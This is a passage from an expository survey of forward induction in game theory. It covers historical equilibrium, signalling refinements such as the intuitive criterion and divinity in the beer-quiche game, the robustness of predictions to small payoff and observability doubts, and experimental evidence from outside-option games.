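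*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) proposes historical equilibrium, in which players treat observed moves as evidence about complete plans. Each player chooses baseline probabilities for their own moves and "interaction weights", which make some combinations of moves by different players more likely. The joint probability of each combination of plans is the product of these probabilities and weights, rescaled so that the total is 1. A historical equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the players' choices of probabilities and weights, and every finite game has one if players may randomize over those choices.

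Seven's main example is a centipede game with three moves. Player 1 can stop at once for a payoff of 2. If player 1 continues, player 2 can stop for payoffs of (0, 3). If player 2 also continues, player 1 chooses between stopping for (4, 1) and continuing for (3, 5). Backward induction predicts that player 1 stops at once.

Each player can choose a weight between 1 and 2 that makes it more likely that player 2's move and player 1's second move are both to continue. One historical equilibrium still has player 1 stop immediately. In another, player 1 continues at the first move and both players choose a weight of 2, which gives these probabilities:

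| | Player 1 plans to stop at the third move | Player 1 plans to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 stops | 4/21 | 1/21 |
| Player 2 continues | 8/21 | 8/21 |

Player 2 continues with probability 16/21. Player 1 continues at the third move with probability 1/2 if player 2 continues and 1/5 if player 2 stops. Expected payoffs are 8/3 for player 1 and 3 for player 2, so player 1 does better than by stopping immediately.

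This departs much further from the usual theory than a new rule for interpreting surprises would. At the third move, player 1 gives up 4 for 3 half the time, which violates the definition of rationality used by Battigalli and Siniscalchi. Seven's model allows this because changing player 1's plan for the third move also changes the probability that player 2 continues at the second. But player 2 has already moved by then, so player 1 would stop if able to reconsider. The result depends on player 1 being bound by the plan, or on some other link between the players' choices.

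The limit on the weights also affects whether play can continue. In another of Seven's examples, player 1 gets 200 by stopping at the third move and 40 by continuing. For continued play to be an equilibrium, the product of the two weights would have to exceed 5, but with a limit of 2 on each it can't exceed 4. Player 1 therefore stops immediately and gets 100. Seven also proves that player 1 always stops immediately in centipede games where the players' payoffs always have the same sum and backward induction strictly favours stopping at every move.

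## Games with private information and signalling

In most of the games so far, player 2 knows player 1's payoffs and only has to work out what player 1 will do next. If player 1 has private information about payoffs, an unexpected move is also evidence about that information.

Suppose player 1 in the outside-option game may be ordinary, with the usual payoffs, or contrary. A contrary player 1 also gets 2 from Out, but gets 1 from (T, L) and 3 from (B, R). Player 2's payoffs stay the same, and player 2 doesn't know which kind player 1 is. If player 1 enters, player 2 can infer that player 1 hopes for 3. But an ordinary player 1 would play T to get it, and a contrary one would play B, so player 2 can reasonably reply with either L or R. An ordinary player 1 who expects R will choose Out, which forward induction excluded when player 2 knew player 1's payoffs.

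### Eliminating types and strategies together

A payoff type is a player's private information about payoffs, such as whether the player is ordinary or contrary. It differs from a type in a type structure, which describes what a player believes.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2003), in *Rationalization and Incomplete Information*, apply strong rationalizability to pairs of a payoff type and a strategy. Each round applies the usual test, except that the strategy must be a best reply for its payoff type, and the player must strongly believe in the opponent's surviving pairs rather than only the surviving strategies.

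In the example above, the first round removes the strategy "enter and play B" for an ordinary player 1 and "enter and play T" for a contrary player 1. Later rounds remove no more strategies.

The procedure doesn't require a type structure. An analyst can leave the players' beliefs about each other's information unrestricted or add a belief restriction Δ. If Δ restricts only initial beliefs about payoff types, at least one strategy survives for every type.

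The procedure can make a sharp prediction without any restriction. In one of Battigalli and Siniscalchi's examples, author 1 can work alone or propose a joint project to author 2, and neither knows the other's ability. Suppose abilities are 1, 2 or 3, and an author who works alone earns their own ability. Making a proposal costs author 1 0.4. If author 2 accepts, they split the sum of their abilities plus 0.5 equally. Author 1 then gains only if the colleague who accepts is more able, while author 2 gains only if author 1 is likely to be at least as able. The procedure takes five rounds:

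1. An author 1 with ability 3 never proposes, because no colleague is more able.
2. An author 2 with ability 3 now expects any proposal to come from someone less able, and rejects it.
3. An author 1 with ability 2 stops proposing, because nobody with ability 3 would accept.
4. An author 2 with ability 2 now expects proposals only from authors with ability 1, and rejects them.
5. An author 1 with ability 1 stops proposing too.

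So nobody proposes a joint project. This conclusion holds only if author 2 keeps looking for a rational explanation of a proposal. Otherwise, an author 2 with ability 3 could accept, thinking that an equally able colleague had proposed by mistake.

### Why private information often leaves little to predict

In a signalling game, a sender with private information chooses a message. A receiver who doesn't know the sender's payoff type sees the message and chooses a reply, which ends the game. A message can be any visible action, such as getting a degree or offering a warranty.

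In-Koo Cho and David Kreps introduced the best-known example, the beer-quiche game, in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). The sender is either surly or a wimp and has beer or quiche for breakfast. The receiver sees the breakfast and decides whether to start a fight, but wants to fight only a wimp. Surly senders prefer beer and wimps prefer quiche, but both care twice as much about avoiding a fight as about having their preferred breakfast. The table lists the sender's payoff first.

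| Sender | Beer, fight | Beer, no fight | Quiche, fight | Quiche, no fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surly | 1, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Wimp | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Without a restriction on beliefs, the procedure removes nothing. A surly sender may have quiche if they expect a fight only after beer, and a wimp may have beer if they expect a fight only after quiche. The receiver can therefore attribute either breakfast to either type, and either reply can be rational.

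Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments*, describe an extreme version of this problem. Suppose that, for every strategy, players consider possible a payoff type for which that strategy is best whatever the others do. Every move then has a rational explanation, so strong rationalizability predicts no more than the assumption that players are certain of each other's rationality only at the start of the game.

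In the standard beer-quiche game, both players know that the sender is surly with probability 90%. This prior rules out only the receiver's plan to fight after both breakfasts. The receiver would fight after both only if they thought a wimp at least as likely as a surly sender after each breakfast, which is impossible if 90% of senders are surly. The receiver may still believe that only wimps have beer, or that only wimps have quiche, so either type may choose beer or quiche.

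Battigalli and Prestipino show that one more shared assumption can be enough for a precise prediction. Suppose everyone takes it for granted that a receiver who sees beer will think a surly sender more likely than a wimp:

1. The receiver doesn't fight after beer.
2. A surly sender therefore has beer.
3. If the sender has quiche, the receiver concludes that the sender is a wimp, and fights.
4. A wimp therefore has beer too.

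The same result follows if the players assume that the sender's expectations about the receiver don't depend on the sender's type. A surly sender has quiche only if they think it less likely than beer to provoke a fight, while a wimp has beer only if they think the reverse. With the same expectations in both cases, a sender can't plan to have quiche if surly and beer if a wimp. So if the receiver sees beer, either both types planned to have it or only the surly type did. The receiver then thinks the sender is at least 90% likely to be surly and doesn't fight, and the remaining steps are the same as before.

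Battigalli and Prestipino point out that this second assumption is easiest to understand if a chance draw determines the sender's type, because a sender who hasn't yet seen the draw can have expectations that are independent of it. If the sender has always been surly, the sender was never unsure of being surly, so the assumption has to concern what the receiver believes about the sender's expectations.

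### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps instead assumed that the players expect a particular equilibrium outcome, meaning how often each type sends each message and receives each reply. They then asked whether a sender could gain by deviating from it if the receiver looked for a sensible explanation for the deviation.

The beer-quiche game has two equilibrium outcomes, one in which both types of sender have beer and one in which both have quiche. In either case, the receiver learns nothing from the breakfast, so the receiver still thinks the sender is surly with probability 90% and doesn't fight. The sender doesn't switch because the receiver would fight after seeing the other breakfast.

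The intuitive criterion tests an outcome in three steps, which an analyst applies to each message that nobody is expected to send:

1. Exclude every type whose payoff in the expected outcome is higher than the best it could get from the message, assuming that the receiver's reply is rational for some belief about the sender.
2. Find the receiver's best replies to beliefs that give positive probability only to the remaining types.
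3. Reject the outcome if some type would do better than in the expected outcome whichever of these replies the receiver chose.

If the first step excludes every type, the message can't upset the outcome, because no sender could gain from it.

When the players expect quiche, a surly sender gets 2 and a wimp gets 3. Beer would give a wimp at most 2 but could give a surly sender 3, so the first step excludes wimps and leaves only the surly type. A receiver who is certain that the sender is surly doesn't fight, so a surly sender gains by having beer, and the quiche outcome fails.

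When the players expect both types to choose beer, a surly sender gets 3 and a wimp gets 2. Quiche would give a surly sender at most 2, so the receiver infers that a sender who chooses quiche is a wimp. The receiver then fights, which leaves the wimp with 1 instead of 2. Neither type gains by switching to quiche, so the beer outcome passes the forward-induction test.

The expected outcome here corresponds to Out in the outside-option game. A sender who gives up a known payoff must be hoping for more, and only some types could get more. In 1990, Sobel, Stole and Zapater used this similarity to study such tests. They replaced the expected path with a sure payoff, so that the sender either takes that payoff or sends an unexpected message, and asked whether taking the sure payoff is rationalizable.

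### What the criterion assumes about beliefs

Battigalli and Siniscalchi use strong belief to state the assumptions behind the criterion. They start with a hypothesis about the sender that has three parts:

- The sender is rational.
- The sender's initial beliefs agree with the expected outcome.
- The sender is initially certain that the receiver is rational.

The receiver is rational, has initial beliefs that agree with the outcome, and strongly believes this hypothesis as a whole. An outcome passes the intuitive criterion exactly when a receiver who expects it can also be certain at the start that the sender is rational, expects it too, and is certain that the receiver reasons this way.

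The quiche outcome does not meet this condition. A surly sender who satisfies the hypothesis might have beer, because a rational receiver might not fight, but a wimp who satisfies it would not have beer. Beer is therefore consistent with the hypothesis, and a receiver who sees it has to conclude that the sender is surly. A surly sender who is certain that the receiver will reach this conclusion has beer, so the receiver can't be certain that the sender reasons this way and still expect surly senders to have quiche.

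If no type could gain from an unexpected message, the message contradicts the hypothesis, so strong belief does not restrict what the receiver thinks after seeing it.

A weaker test, equilibrium dominance, omits the third part of the hypothesis. A type might then send a message hoping for a reply that no rational receiver would give, so the receiver can rule out fewer types.

The players also don't have to agree on what would follow an unexpected message. Battigalli and Siniscalchi apply the criterion to self-confirming equilibria, in which players have correct beliefs about what happens on the expected path but may be wrong about replies to messages that nobody sends. Different types of sender may expect different replies to the same unsent message.

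### Repeating the test

Excluding a type can rule out some replies, and without those replies another type may have no reason to send the message. The iterated intuitive criterion repeats the first two steps until nothing changes.

For example, suppose a sender may be of type x, y or z, and the receiver has three possible replies to an unexpected message: a, b and c. The receiver's best reply is c if the sender is of type x, b if y, and a if z, and any other reply gives the receiver a payoff of zero. The table shows how much each type would gain or lose compared with the expected outcome.

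| Sender's type | Reply a | Reply b | Reply c |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| y | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| z | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Type x always loses, so the criterion excludes it. The receiver then has no reason to choose c. Type z would gain from a but lose from b, so the outcome passes the ordinary criterion. But without c, type y can't gain either. If the receiver excludes y too, only type z remains, so the receiver replies with a and type z gains. The outcome therefore fails the iterated criterion.

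Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2003) derive this criterion from Δ-rationalizability. The restriction Δ requires both players' initial beliefs to agree with the outcome. In the beer-quiche game, the sender is then certain that having the expected breakfast will avoid a fight, and the receiver expects both types to have it. The next table applies this to each outcome.

| Round | Players expect quiche | Players expect beer |
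|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wimp drops beer; the receiver won't fight after quiche | A surly sender drops quiche; the receiver won't fight after beer |
| 2 | The receiver attributes beer to a surly sender and won't fight | The receiver attributes quiche to a wimp and will fight |
| 3 | A surly sender drops quiche | A wimp drops quiche |
| 4 | The receiver can't expect surly senders to have quiche, so no plan survives | Nothing changes |

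On the left, the receiver initially assigns 90% probability to the sender being surly and having quiche, but the third round has removed that pair, so no belief can satisfy both the restriction and the procedure. On the right, the players can keep expecting beer.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that a self-confirming outcome passes the iterated criterion exactly when this procedure leaves some strategies after every round. They also report that an outcome passes the ordinary criterion exactly when some strategies remain after the fourth round.

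A known outcome is a much stronger restriction than a known prior because it specifies what each type gives up by sending an unexpected message, as well as how common each type is.

### Which type is easier to tempt

The intuitive criterion excludes a type only if that type could not gain by deviating. Suppose a wimp who has beer and avoids a fight gets 4 instead of 2. In the outcome where both types have quiche, either type could now gain by switching to beer if the receiver then did not fight. A surly sender's payoff would rise from 2 to 3 and a wimp's from 3 to 4. The criterion therefore excludes neither type, so the receiver may take beer as a sign of a wimp and fight, and the quiche outcome satisfies the criterion.

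However, a surly sender gains from beer whenever a wimp would, and sometimes when a wimp would not. Let p be the probability that the receiver won't fight after beer. Beer is worth 1 + 2p to a surly sender, who gains if p is above 1/2. It is worth 4p to a wimp, who gains only if p is above 3/4.

In *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (1987), Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel built a test called divine equilibrium on such comparisons. If one type is easier to tempt than another in this sense, the receiver must not lower the odds of the first type relative to the second after an unexpected message. A surly sender is nine times as likely as a wimp at the start, and so must be at least nine times as likely after the receiver sees beer. The receiver then doesn't fight, so a surly sender prefers beer, and the test rules out the outcome in which both types choose quiche.

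Another test, D1, requires the receiver to give zero probability to the type that is harder to tempt, and so to be certain that a sender who has beer is surly. D1 and Banks and Sobel's condition, divinity, both reject the quiche outcome here. They can disagree if, after beer, the receiver has more to lose by not fighting a wimp and so avoids a fight only when at least 95% sure that the sender is surly. Divinity allows the receiver to be only 90% sure and to fight, so the quiche outcome passes divinity but still fails D1.

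Both tests compare the types as if they expected the same p. If surly senders expected p to be 0.4 and wimps expected 0.8, only wimps would have beer. Battigalli and Catonini (2024), in *The epistemic spirit of divinity*, explicitly assume that the sender's beliefs don't depend on the sender's type. In their theory, the players start with common belief in this independence and in the expected outcome.

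The example shows how much this assumption can justify. Let F(x) be the probability, according to a receiver trying to explain beer, that the sender's p is above x. If p is independent of type and senders have beer when they expect to gain, then

P(surly given beer) = 0.9 × F(1/2) / (0.9 × F(1/2) + 0.1 × F(3/4)).

F(1/2) can't be smaller than F(3/4), so this probability is at least 0.9, as divinity requires. But it need not be 1. If the receiver thinks that anyone who has beer must have been sure of avoiding a fight, F(1/2) and F(3/4) are equal and the probability stays at 0.9. Independence therefore supports divinity's conclusion in this example, but not D1's stronger one.

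Battigalli and Catonini's theory is in general weaker than divine equilibrium, partly because it lets players hold different beliefs about what explains an unexpected message. It is in general stronger than the approach of Sobel and colleagues, because it uses the strictest of the three versions of belief revision from the section on strong belief. Battigalli and Catonini explain that this version requires the receiver's explanations of different unexpected messages to be consistent with one another, and suggest that people might meet this requirement through deep introspection or because it is built into how they form beliefs.

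*Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) derives restrictions similar to divinity from a learning model in which patient senders experiment with messages that might improve their payoffs.

### The Stiglitz critique

The main objection to these tests, often called the Stiglitz critique after the economist Joseph Stiglitz, is that they cut the reasoning short. Suppose the players in the original beer-quiche game expect quiche, but everyone understands why a surly sender would switch to beer. A sender who still has quiche must be a wimp, so the receiver fights after quiche. A wimp now gets 1 from quiche instead of 3, and so prefers beer, which gives 2. Beer is then no longer a sign of a surly sender, although the case for switching assumed that it was.

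In the original game, this doesn't save the quiche outcome. If both types have beer, the receiver still thinks the sender is surly with probability 90% and doesn't fight, so a surly sender gets 3 and does better by switching.

The critique has more force if the receiver must be 95% sure that a sender who has beer is surly before choosing not to fight, and the sender's payoffs stay as in the original table. The intuitive criterion still rejects the quiche equilibrium, because it rules out wimps after beer and so leaves the receiver certain that the sender is surly. But if wimps follow surly senders in switching to beer, the receiver is only 90% sure and fights. A surly sender then gets 1, less than the 2 they had before anyone switched.

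This game has only one other equilibrium outcome. Surly senders have beer, and wimps have it with probability 9/19, which makes the receiver exactly 95% sure that a sender who has beer is surly. The receiver fights half the time after beer and always after quiche. Surly senders get 2 and wimps get 1, whereas the outcome that the criterion rejects gives surly senders 2 and wimps 3. The surly sender was supposed to deviate from the rejected outcome to earn more than 2, but still earns 2 in the new equilibrium.

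Defenders of the criterion can reply that the critique changes the assumptions halfway through. In a passage that Battigalli and Siniscalchi quote, Cho and Kreps acknowledge that the criterion "relies heavily on the common knowledge of the fixed candidate equilibrium outcome". A receiver who expects both types to have quiche learns nothing from seeing it. The receiver can treat quiche as proof that the sender is a wimp only if he has stopped expecting that outcome.

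The elimination in the previous table makes this reply more precise, because it starts from the assumption that the players expect quiche and reaches a contradiction in the fourth round. The critique describes what might happen after they give up that expectation, but it does not remove the contradiction. The contradiction still follows when the receiver needs to be 95% sure that the sender is surly, since in the second round the receiver is certain that a sender who has beer is surly.

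Under this defence, the criterion tests whether players who reason this way can share an expectation. The defence gives no reason to think that they will move to an outcome that passes the test, or that a sender who deviates from the old pattern will be better off.

Whether the critique matters in practice depends on how the deviation arises. If a community has long had quiche for breakfast and one surly newcomer tries beer, receivers have no reason to change how they treat people who have quiche, so the newcomer's signal can work. But if every surly sender reads the same advice and everyone knows it, having quiche becomes evidence that a sender is a wimp, and wimps have a reason to switch to beer too.

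Another response, proposed by George Mailath, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite in 1993, is to use a different test called "undefeated equilibrium", which treats an unexpected message as a suggestion to move to another equilibrium where some types send it. The message rules out the original equilibrium only if every type that sends it in the other equilibrium does at least as well there, and at least one does better. In the game where the receiver needs to be 95% sure, the quiche equilibrium survives this test because wimps who have beer in the other equilibrium get 1 instead of 3.

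But the quiche outcome also survives in the original game, where switching to beer would reduce a wimp's payoff from 3 to 2. This seems too lenient, because a surly sender in that game gains from having beer whether or not wimps do the same. The quiche outcome therefore depends on the receiver fighting a sender who is probably surly.

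## Small doubts about payoffs and memory

In the previous section, an ordinary player 1 could choose Out because player 2 thought player 1 might be contrary. A much smaller doubt about player 1's payoffs can have the same effect.

### A rare type of player 1

Suppose player 1 has the usual payoffs in the outside-option game with probability 1 − ε. With small probability ε, player 1 is a rare type who gets 5 from entering and playing B, whatever player 2 does. This type always enters and plays B, since no other choice gives it more than 3. Player 2's payoffs are unchanged, and only player 1 knows player 1's type.

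If player 2 expects an ordinary player 1 to take Out, player 2 attributes entry to the rare type, expects B, and replies with R. An ordinary player 1 who foresees this stays out, because Out gives 2 and entering gives at most 1. The argument holds whether ε is one in ten or one in a billion.

The original argument against Out is that entering and playing B is irrational, and player 2 still thinks player 1 is rational after seeing entry, so player 2 expects T. Here player 2 still thinks player 1 is rational, but entering and playing B is irrational only for the ordinary type. After seeing entry, player 2 stops believing that player 1 has the usual payoffs, and B is a rational choice for a type with different payoffs.

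The doubt doesn't rule out entry followed by (T, L). Let q be the probability that an ordinary player 1 enters and plays T. After entry, player 2 gives T a probability of

(1 − ε)q / ((1 − ε)q + ε).

L is the better reply if this probability is above 3/4, which requires q to be above 3ε/(1 − ε). If ε is 1%, that threshold is about 3%. So when the doubt is tiny, Out survives only if player 2 is also nearly certain that ordinary players stay out.

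### Equilibria in nearby games

Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1988), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, argue that an analyst should hesitate to reject an equilibrium outcome if it can't be rejected in games arbitrarily close to the original. They consider several ways to measure how close two games are.

In the game with the rare type, each type of player 1 would strictly lose by deviating from the equilibrium with Out, and so would player 2. Entry has probability ε in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule determines what player 2 believes after seeing it. A forward-induction test that restricts beliefs only after moves that have probability zero therefore doesn't rule out the equilibrium, even though the same outcome fails such tests when ε is zero.

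Small doubts don't support every equilibrium, however. In Selten's game from the first section, player 2 threatens to choose 0 for both players. If there is a probability ε that player 2 is a type who would carry out this threat, player 1 expects 3(1 − ε) from passing the move to player 2, which is more than the 1 from ending the game whenever ε is below 2/3. An ordinary player 2 moves last and knows their own payoffs, so they don't need to interpret an unexpected move by player 1 and have no reason to carry out the threat.

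### When almost any payoffs are possible

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2007), in *Interactive epistemology in games with payoff uncertainty*, ask what happens if players can explain a surprise by almost any change in payoffs. They describe uncertainty as slight when everyone initially assigns probability at least p to the usual payoffs, probability at least p to others doing the same, and so on. As p approaches 1, this becomes common certainty of the usual payoffs at the start of the game, although players may still change their minds later.

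A game is called rich if, for any strategy of a player and any beliefs about opponents, the player has a possible payoff type for which that strategy is a best reply. This holds if each player has one possible type that is indifferent among all outcomes.

Forward induction then adds nothing to initial common belief in rationality, as in the extreme case from the previous section, where every move has a rational explanation. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove this for rich games in which each player's payoffs depend only on that player's own type and everyone is initially certain of the usual payoffs. Out therefore survives in the outside-option game.

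Doubts this broad also undermine the backward-induction path. With them, player 1 can again rationally continue at the first move of the four-move centipede from the section on forward and backward induction.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi compare their result with a 1990 result by Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg. Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure removes weakly dominated strategies in the first round but only strictly dominated ones afterwards. In the outside-option game, R is only weakly dominated when the second round begins, so the procedure doesn't remove it.

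Choosing a different refinement doesn't solve the problem either. *Higher Order Beliefs in Dynamic Environments* (Penta, 2009) studies a solution based on players' initial belief in each other's rationality. It shows that if payoff uncertainty is rich enough and this solution allows several outcomes, each is the only one it allows under some beliefs arbitrarily close to the original ones. Beliefs are close if the players' beliefs about payoffs, about each other's beliefs, and so on are almost the same up to a high but finite level. A rule that excludes one of the outcomes will therefore be wrong in some situations that an analyst could hardly tell apart from the original.

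### How one doubt spreads

Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, provides a way to study narrower doubts, in which only certain payoffs are possible. Applied to the outside-option game with the rare type, this method traces a chain of beliefs:

1. A player 2 who is certain that player 1 is the rare type replies to entry with R.
2. An ordinary player 1 who is certain of facing this player 2 takes Out.
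3. Another player 2 thinks player 1 is almost certainly the ordinary player described in step 2. This player 2 expects only the rare type to enter, and also replies with R.
4. An ordinary player 1 who expects to face the player 2 in step 3 takes Out, and so on.

The chain can be any length. Both players may be almost certain that player 1 is ordinary, almost certain that the other thinks so, and so on through many levels, yet Out and R can still be their only rational choices. No similar chain leads to T and L, because no type of player 1 has to play T regardless of player 2's reply. Out is therefore the sharpest prediction that holds under every small change in initial beliefs, although forward induction originally excluded it.

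Adding a second rare type, for whom entering and playing T is always best, creates a second chain that leads to L and to entry by an ordinary player 1. Out is then the only rational choice for an ordinary player 1 under some nearby beliefs, and entry is under others, so the analyst can't safely exclude either.

Wang's example is an outside-option game in which both ways of coordinating give each player a payoff of 3. If the only rare type always enters and plays left, the robust prediction is that player 1 enters and both play left. If there is also a rare type that always enters and plays right, none of the original possibilities can be excluded. Doubts about payoffs can therefore make a prediction more precise or less precise, depending on which payoffs people consider possible.

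### Possible payoffs and their probabilities

Making the rare type possible matters more than raising its probability. Even when ε is zero, so that the players start out certain that player 1 is ordinary, forward induction allows Out as long as they still consider the rare type possible. Player 2 may expect Out and, if player 1 enters, attribute the entry to the rare type, just as when ε is positive.

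This is why Wang can prove that strong rationalizability withstands small changes in initial beliefs when the list of possible payoffs is fixed. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin reached a similar result earlier. They also study players who disagree about the list itself and keep their own lists throughout the game, a case in which forward induction is much more fragile.

For example, suppose player 1 gets 2.01 instead of 3 from (T, L). If everyone knows this, entry still signals T, since player 1 can gain 0.01 by entering. But suppose player 1 thinks player 2 believes this payoff is 1.99 and has ruled out anything higher. Player 2 would then see no rational reason for entry and could expect B. A supposed difference of 0.02 in one payoff may therefore lead player 1 to stay out.

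Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that backward rationalizability is robust to disagreements of this kind. In this example, it allows player 2 to reply with either L or R, whichever payoff player 2 has in mind. It is robust here because it does not use the inference that the disagreement removes, which also makes its prediction less precise.

### Doubts about what players observe

Players can also know each other's payoffs but be unsure what an opponent will see. Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2022), in *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge*, study two-player games in which the players may move simultaneously or one may see the other's move before choosing their own.

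In the main example, players 1 and 2 get 4 and 2 if both choose the first option, 2 and 4 if both choose the second, and 1 and 1 if both choose the third. Otherwise both get 0. If player 2 is known to see player 1's choice, player 1 chooses the first option and player 2 follows.

Now suppose player 2 can't see player 1's choice and both players know this, but player 2 thinks that player 1 expects to be observed. Player 2 then expects player 1 to choose the first option, and chooses it too. If player 1 knows that player 2 thinks this way, player 1 also chooses it. Penta and Zuazo-Garin repeat the argument through any finite number of levels. They show that if everyone knows that player 1 cannot see player 2's choice, player 1's favourite equilibrium is the only possible result for almost all belief hierarchies, in a precise mathematical sense.

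If either player might see the other's choice, the first two options remain possible for both players, but a robust prediction can leave out the third. By contrast, Penta and Zuazo-Garin point out that if doubts about payoffs were broad enough, an analyst could not rule out any outcome of this game.

The battle of the sexes in the outside-option game has the same structure. Considered on its own, it leads to (T, L) if the only doubt is whether player 2 sees player 1's choice. Entry is then worth 3, which supports the forward-induction outcome. Doubt about whether player 1 sees player 2's choice instead favours (B, R) and makes entry worth only 1.

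Wang applies a similar idea to the beer-quiche game, by allowing the receiver to know whether the sender is surly or a wimp. Suppose the sender is surly with probability 90%, as before:

1. A sender who thinks the receiver knows their type has their preferred breakfast, because it won't affect whether there is a fight.
2. A receiver who doesn't know the type, but thinks the sender believes otherwise, takes beer as a sign of a surly sender and quiche as a sign of a wimp. The receiver fights only after quiche.
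3. A sender who expects this has beer, whichever type they are.
4. A receiver who expects both types to have beer doesn't fight after seeing it, since the sender is probably surly. If the receiver sees quiche, the remaining explanation is a wimp who thinks the receiver knows their type, so the receiver fights.

The sharpest robust prediction is therefore that both types have beer, which is also the outcome that satisfies the intuitive criterion. Wang reaches this prediction without assuming that the players expect a particular equilibrium. However, if wimps are at least as common as surly senders, the robust prediction allows wimps to have either breakfast.

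### Forgetting that player 1 had a choice

Entry can signal T only if player 2 remembers that player 1 gave up a payoff of 2. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) examine what happens if a player can deliberately forget such facts. They describe the technology as a pill, but they have in mind software agents, such as language models running in secure hardware, that can credibly commit to deleting information.

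In one example, a firm decides whether to enter a market where an incumbent already operates. Sometimes, though, that firm has always been in the market and never had to decide. The incumbent can take a pill that erases its memory of which situation applies, and the other firm can see it take the pill.

The same idea works in the outside-option game. Suppose that, with probability m, player 1 has no outside option and the players go straight to the battle of the sexes. Player 2 takes the pill in both situations. In one equilibrium, a player 1 without the option plays B, a player 1 with the option takes Out, and player 2 plays R. If a player 1 with the option enters instead, player 2 can't tell that anything unexpected has happened and still plays R.

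Schlegel and Sun require the situation without an entry decision to be sufficiently likely. With these payoffs, R is the best reply if m is above 1/4. Even if every player 1 with the option enters and plays T, the probability of T is at most 1 − m, which is below the 3/4 needed to make L worthwhile.

Player 2 benefits from forgetting the entry. If player 2 remembered it, player 2 would expect T, play L and get a payoff of 1. But if player 1 sees player 2 take the pill, player 1 expects R and would play B after entering. Player 2 would then get 3 and player 1 only 1, so player 1 takes Out.

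Memory loss by player 1 could also weaken the signal, much as the signal disappears in van Damme's example when separate agents make the two choices.

### How much robustness to require

Requiring a prediction to survive every possible doubt is demanding. Wang argues that rich payoff uncertainty can remove the features that make sequential games interesting, because it lets players explain any move by supposing suitable payoffs. But analysts often know enough to rule out many of these explanations. For instance, they may know that a firm wants to make a profit without knowing its exact costs.

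Forward induction's predictions don't change if the players remain commonly certain of the usual payoffs throughout the game. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that when each player's payoffs depend only on that player's own type, a weaker condition is enough, namely that players strongly believe an opponent is rational and has the usual payoffs. In the outside-option game, an ordinary player 1 can rationally enter and play T, so entry doesn't contradict this belief. Player 2 therefore expects T even if the rare type is logically possible.

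An analyst can also be unsure how likely different payoffs are, as long as the list of possible ones is right. *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward‐Induction Reasoning* proves that restricting initial beliefs about types can only narrow the predicted paths, so an analyst who leaves the probabilities open doesn't miss a possible path. If the rare type belongs on the list, the analyst has to allow for Out. If everyone can firmly exclude that type and any other that would enter to play B, entry still signals T.

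## Evidence from experiments and learning models

In a laboratory version of the outside-option game, forward induction predicts that player 1 enters and plays T, and that player 2 replies with L. But player 1 may enter out of optimism, and player 2 may play L simply because player 1 moved first. An experiment is more informative if it includes a second situation in which the rival explanation predicts the same behaviour as before but forward induction predicts something different or makes no prediction.

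### Outside options in the battle of the sexes

In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) had people play an outside-option game for 22 periods, alternating between the two roles and changing partners. Player 1's payoff from Out equalled the expected payoff from entering and playing T against someone equally likely to choose L or R. In the last 11 periods, which Schipper and Zhou reanalyse, player 1 took Out 20% of the time and entered and played T 78% of the time. Player 2 chose L 92% of the time.

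These figures are close to what forward induction predicts. Schipper and Zhou conclude that only about 8% of participants in player 2's role failed to use it. They compare two versions of level-k thinking. A third-level player 2 who draws conclusions from entry has to choose L, while one who ignores entry could choose either option.

However, Cooper and colleagues also tried an outside option that should have made no difference. In the game used here, this would be like lowering player 1's payoff for Out from 2 to 0.5, so that entry no longer signals T. *Forward induction and entry deterrence* (Brandts, Cabrales and Charness, 2007) reports, in its review of earlier work, that this weak option affected play in the same way as the strong one.

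Cooper and colleagues therefore found "only limited support" for forward induction. They suggest that offering an option to just one player also creates a focal point, an outcome that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. Experimenters have seen a similar effect when they describe one player as moving first, even though the other can't see the move. So the 92% who chose L probably include many people who didn't consider why player 1 had turned down the option.

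Choices alone can't separate these groups. In *Forward induction: Thinking and behavior*, Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016) also asked participants to describe their reasoning in detail. Many descriptions showed an excellent understanding of forward induction. The participants who gave them were more likely to choose as forward induction predicts than those who mentioned the first mover's advantage or reasoned in some other way. This is the most direct evidence that some people use forward induction, although participants may have thought of their reasons after choosing.

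In Schipper and Zhou's game, player 1 can take Out, which pays both players 7, or enter. After entry, (T, L) pays 10 to player 1 and 5 to player 2, (B, R) pays 5 to player 1 and 10 to player 2, and the other two outcomes pay nothing. They report that the 230 participants took Out in 62% of their choices as player 1, and entered and played T in 36%. As player 2, participants chose L 78% of the time.

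Player 1 could fully understand the argument and still be cautious. Against these opponents, entering and playing T would have paid 7.8 on average, only slightly more than the certain 7, and would have paid nothing 22% of the time. A moderately risk-averse player would take the 7. Evdokimov and Rustichini also identify a small group who understood forward induction but were not confident that others did.

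The difference between the roles also fits the elimination procedure, in which player 1 needs one more round of reasoning than player 2. Schipper and Zhou suggest instead that player 1 has no information about player 2 and so treats L and R as equally likely. Entering would then have an expected payoff of 5, so player 1 would take Out. Player 2 has already seen player 1 move and so has less reason to treat the other player's choices as equally likely.

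### When the players could split equally

Balkenborg and Nagel (2015), in *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, report results that are much worse for forward induction. In 1989 and 1990, 154 students in Bonn played this game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 7, 4 | 7, 4 |
| Enter, then T | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Enter, then B | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |

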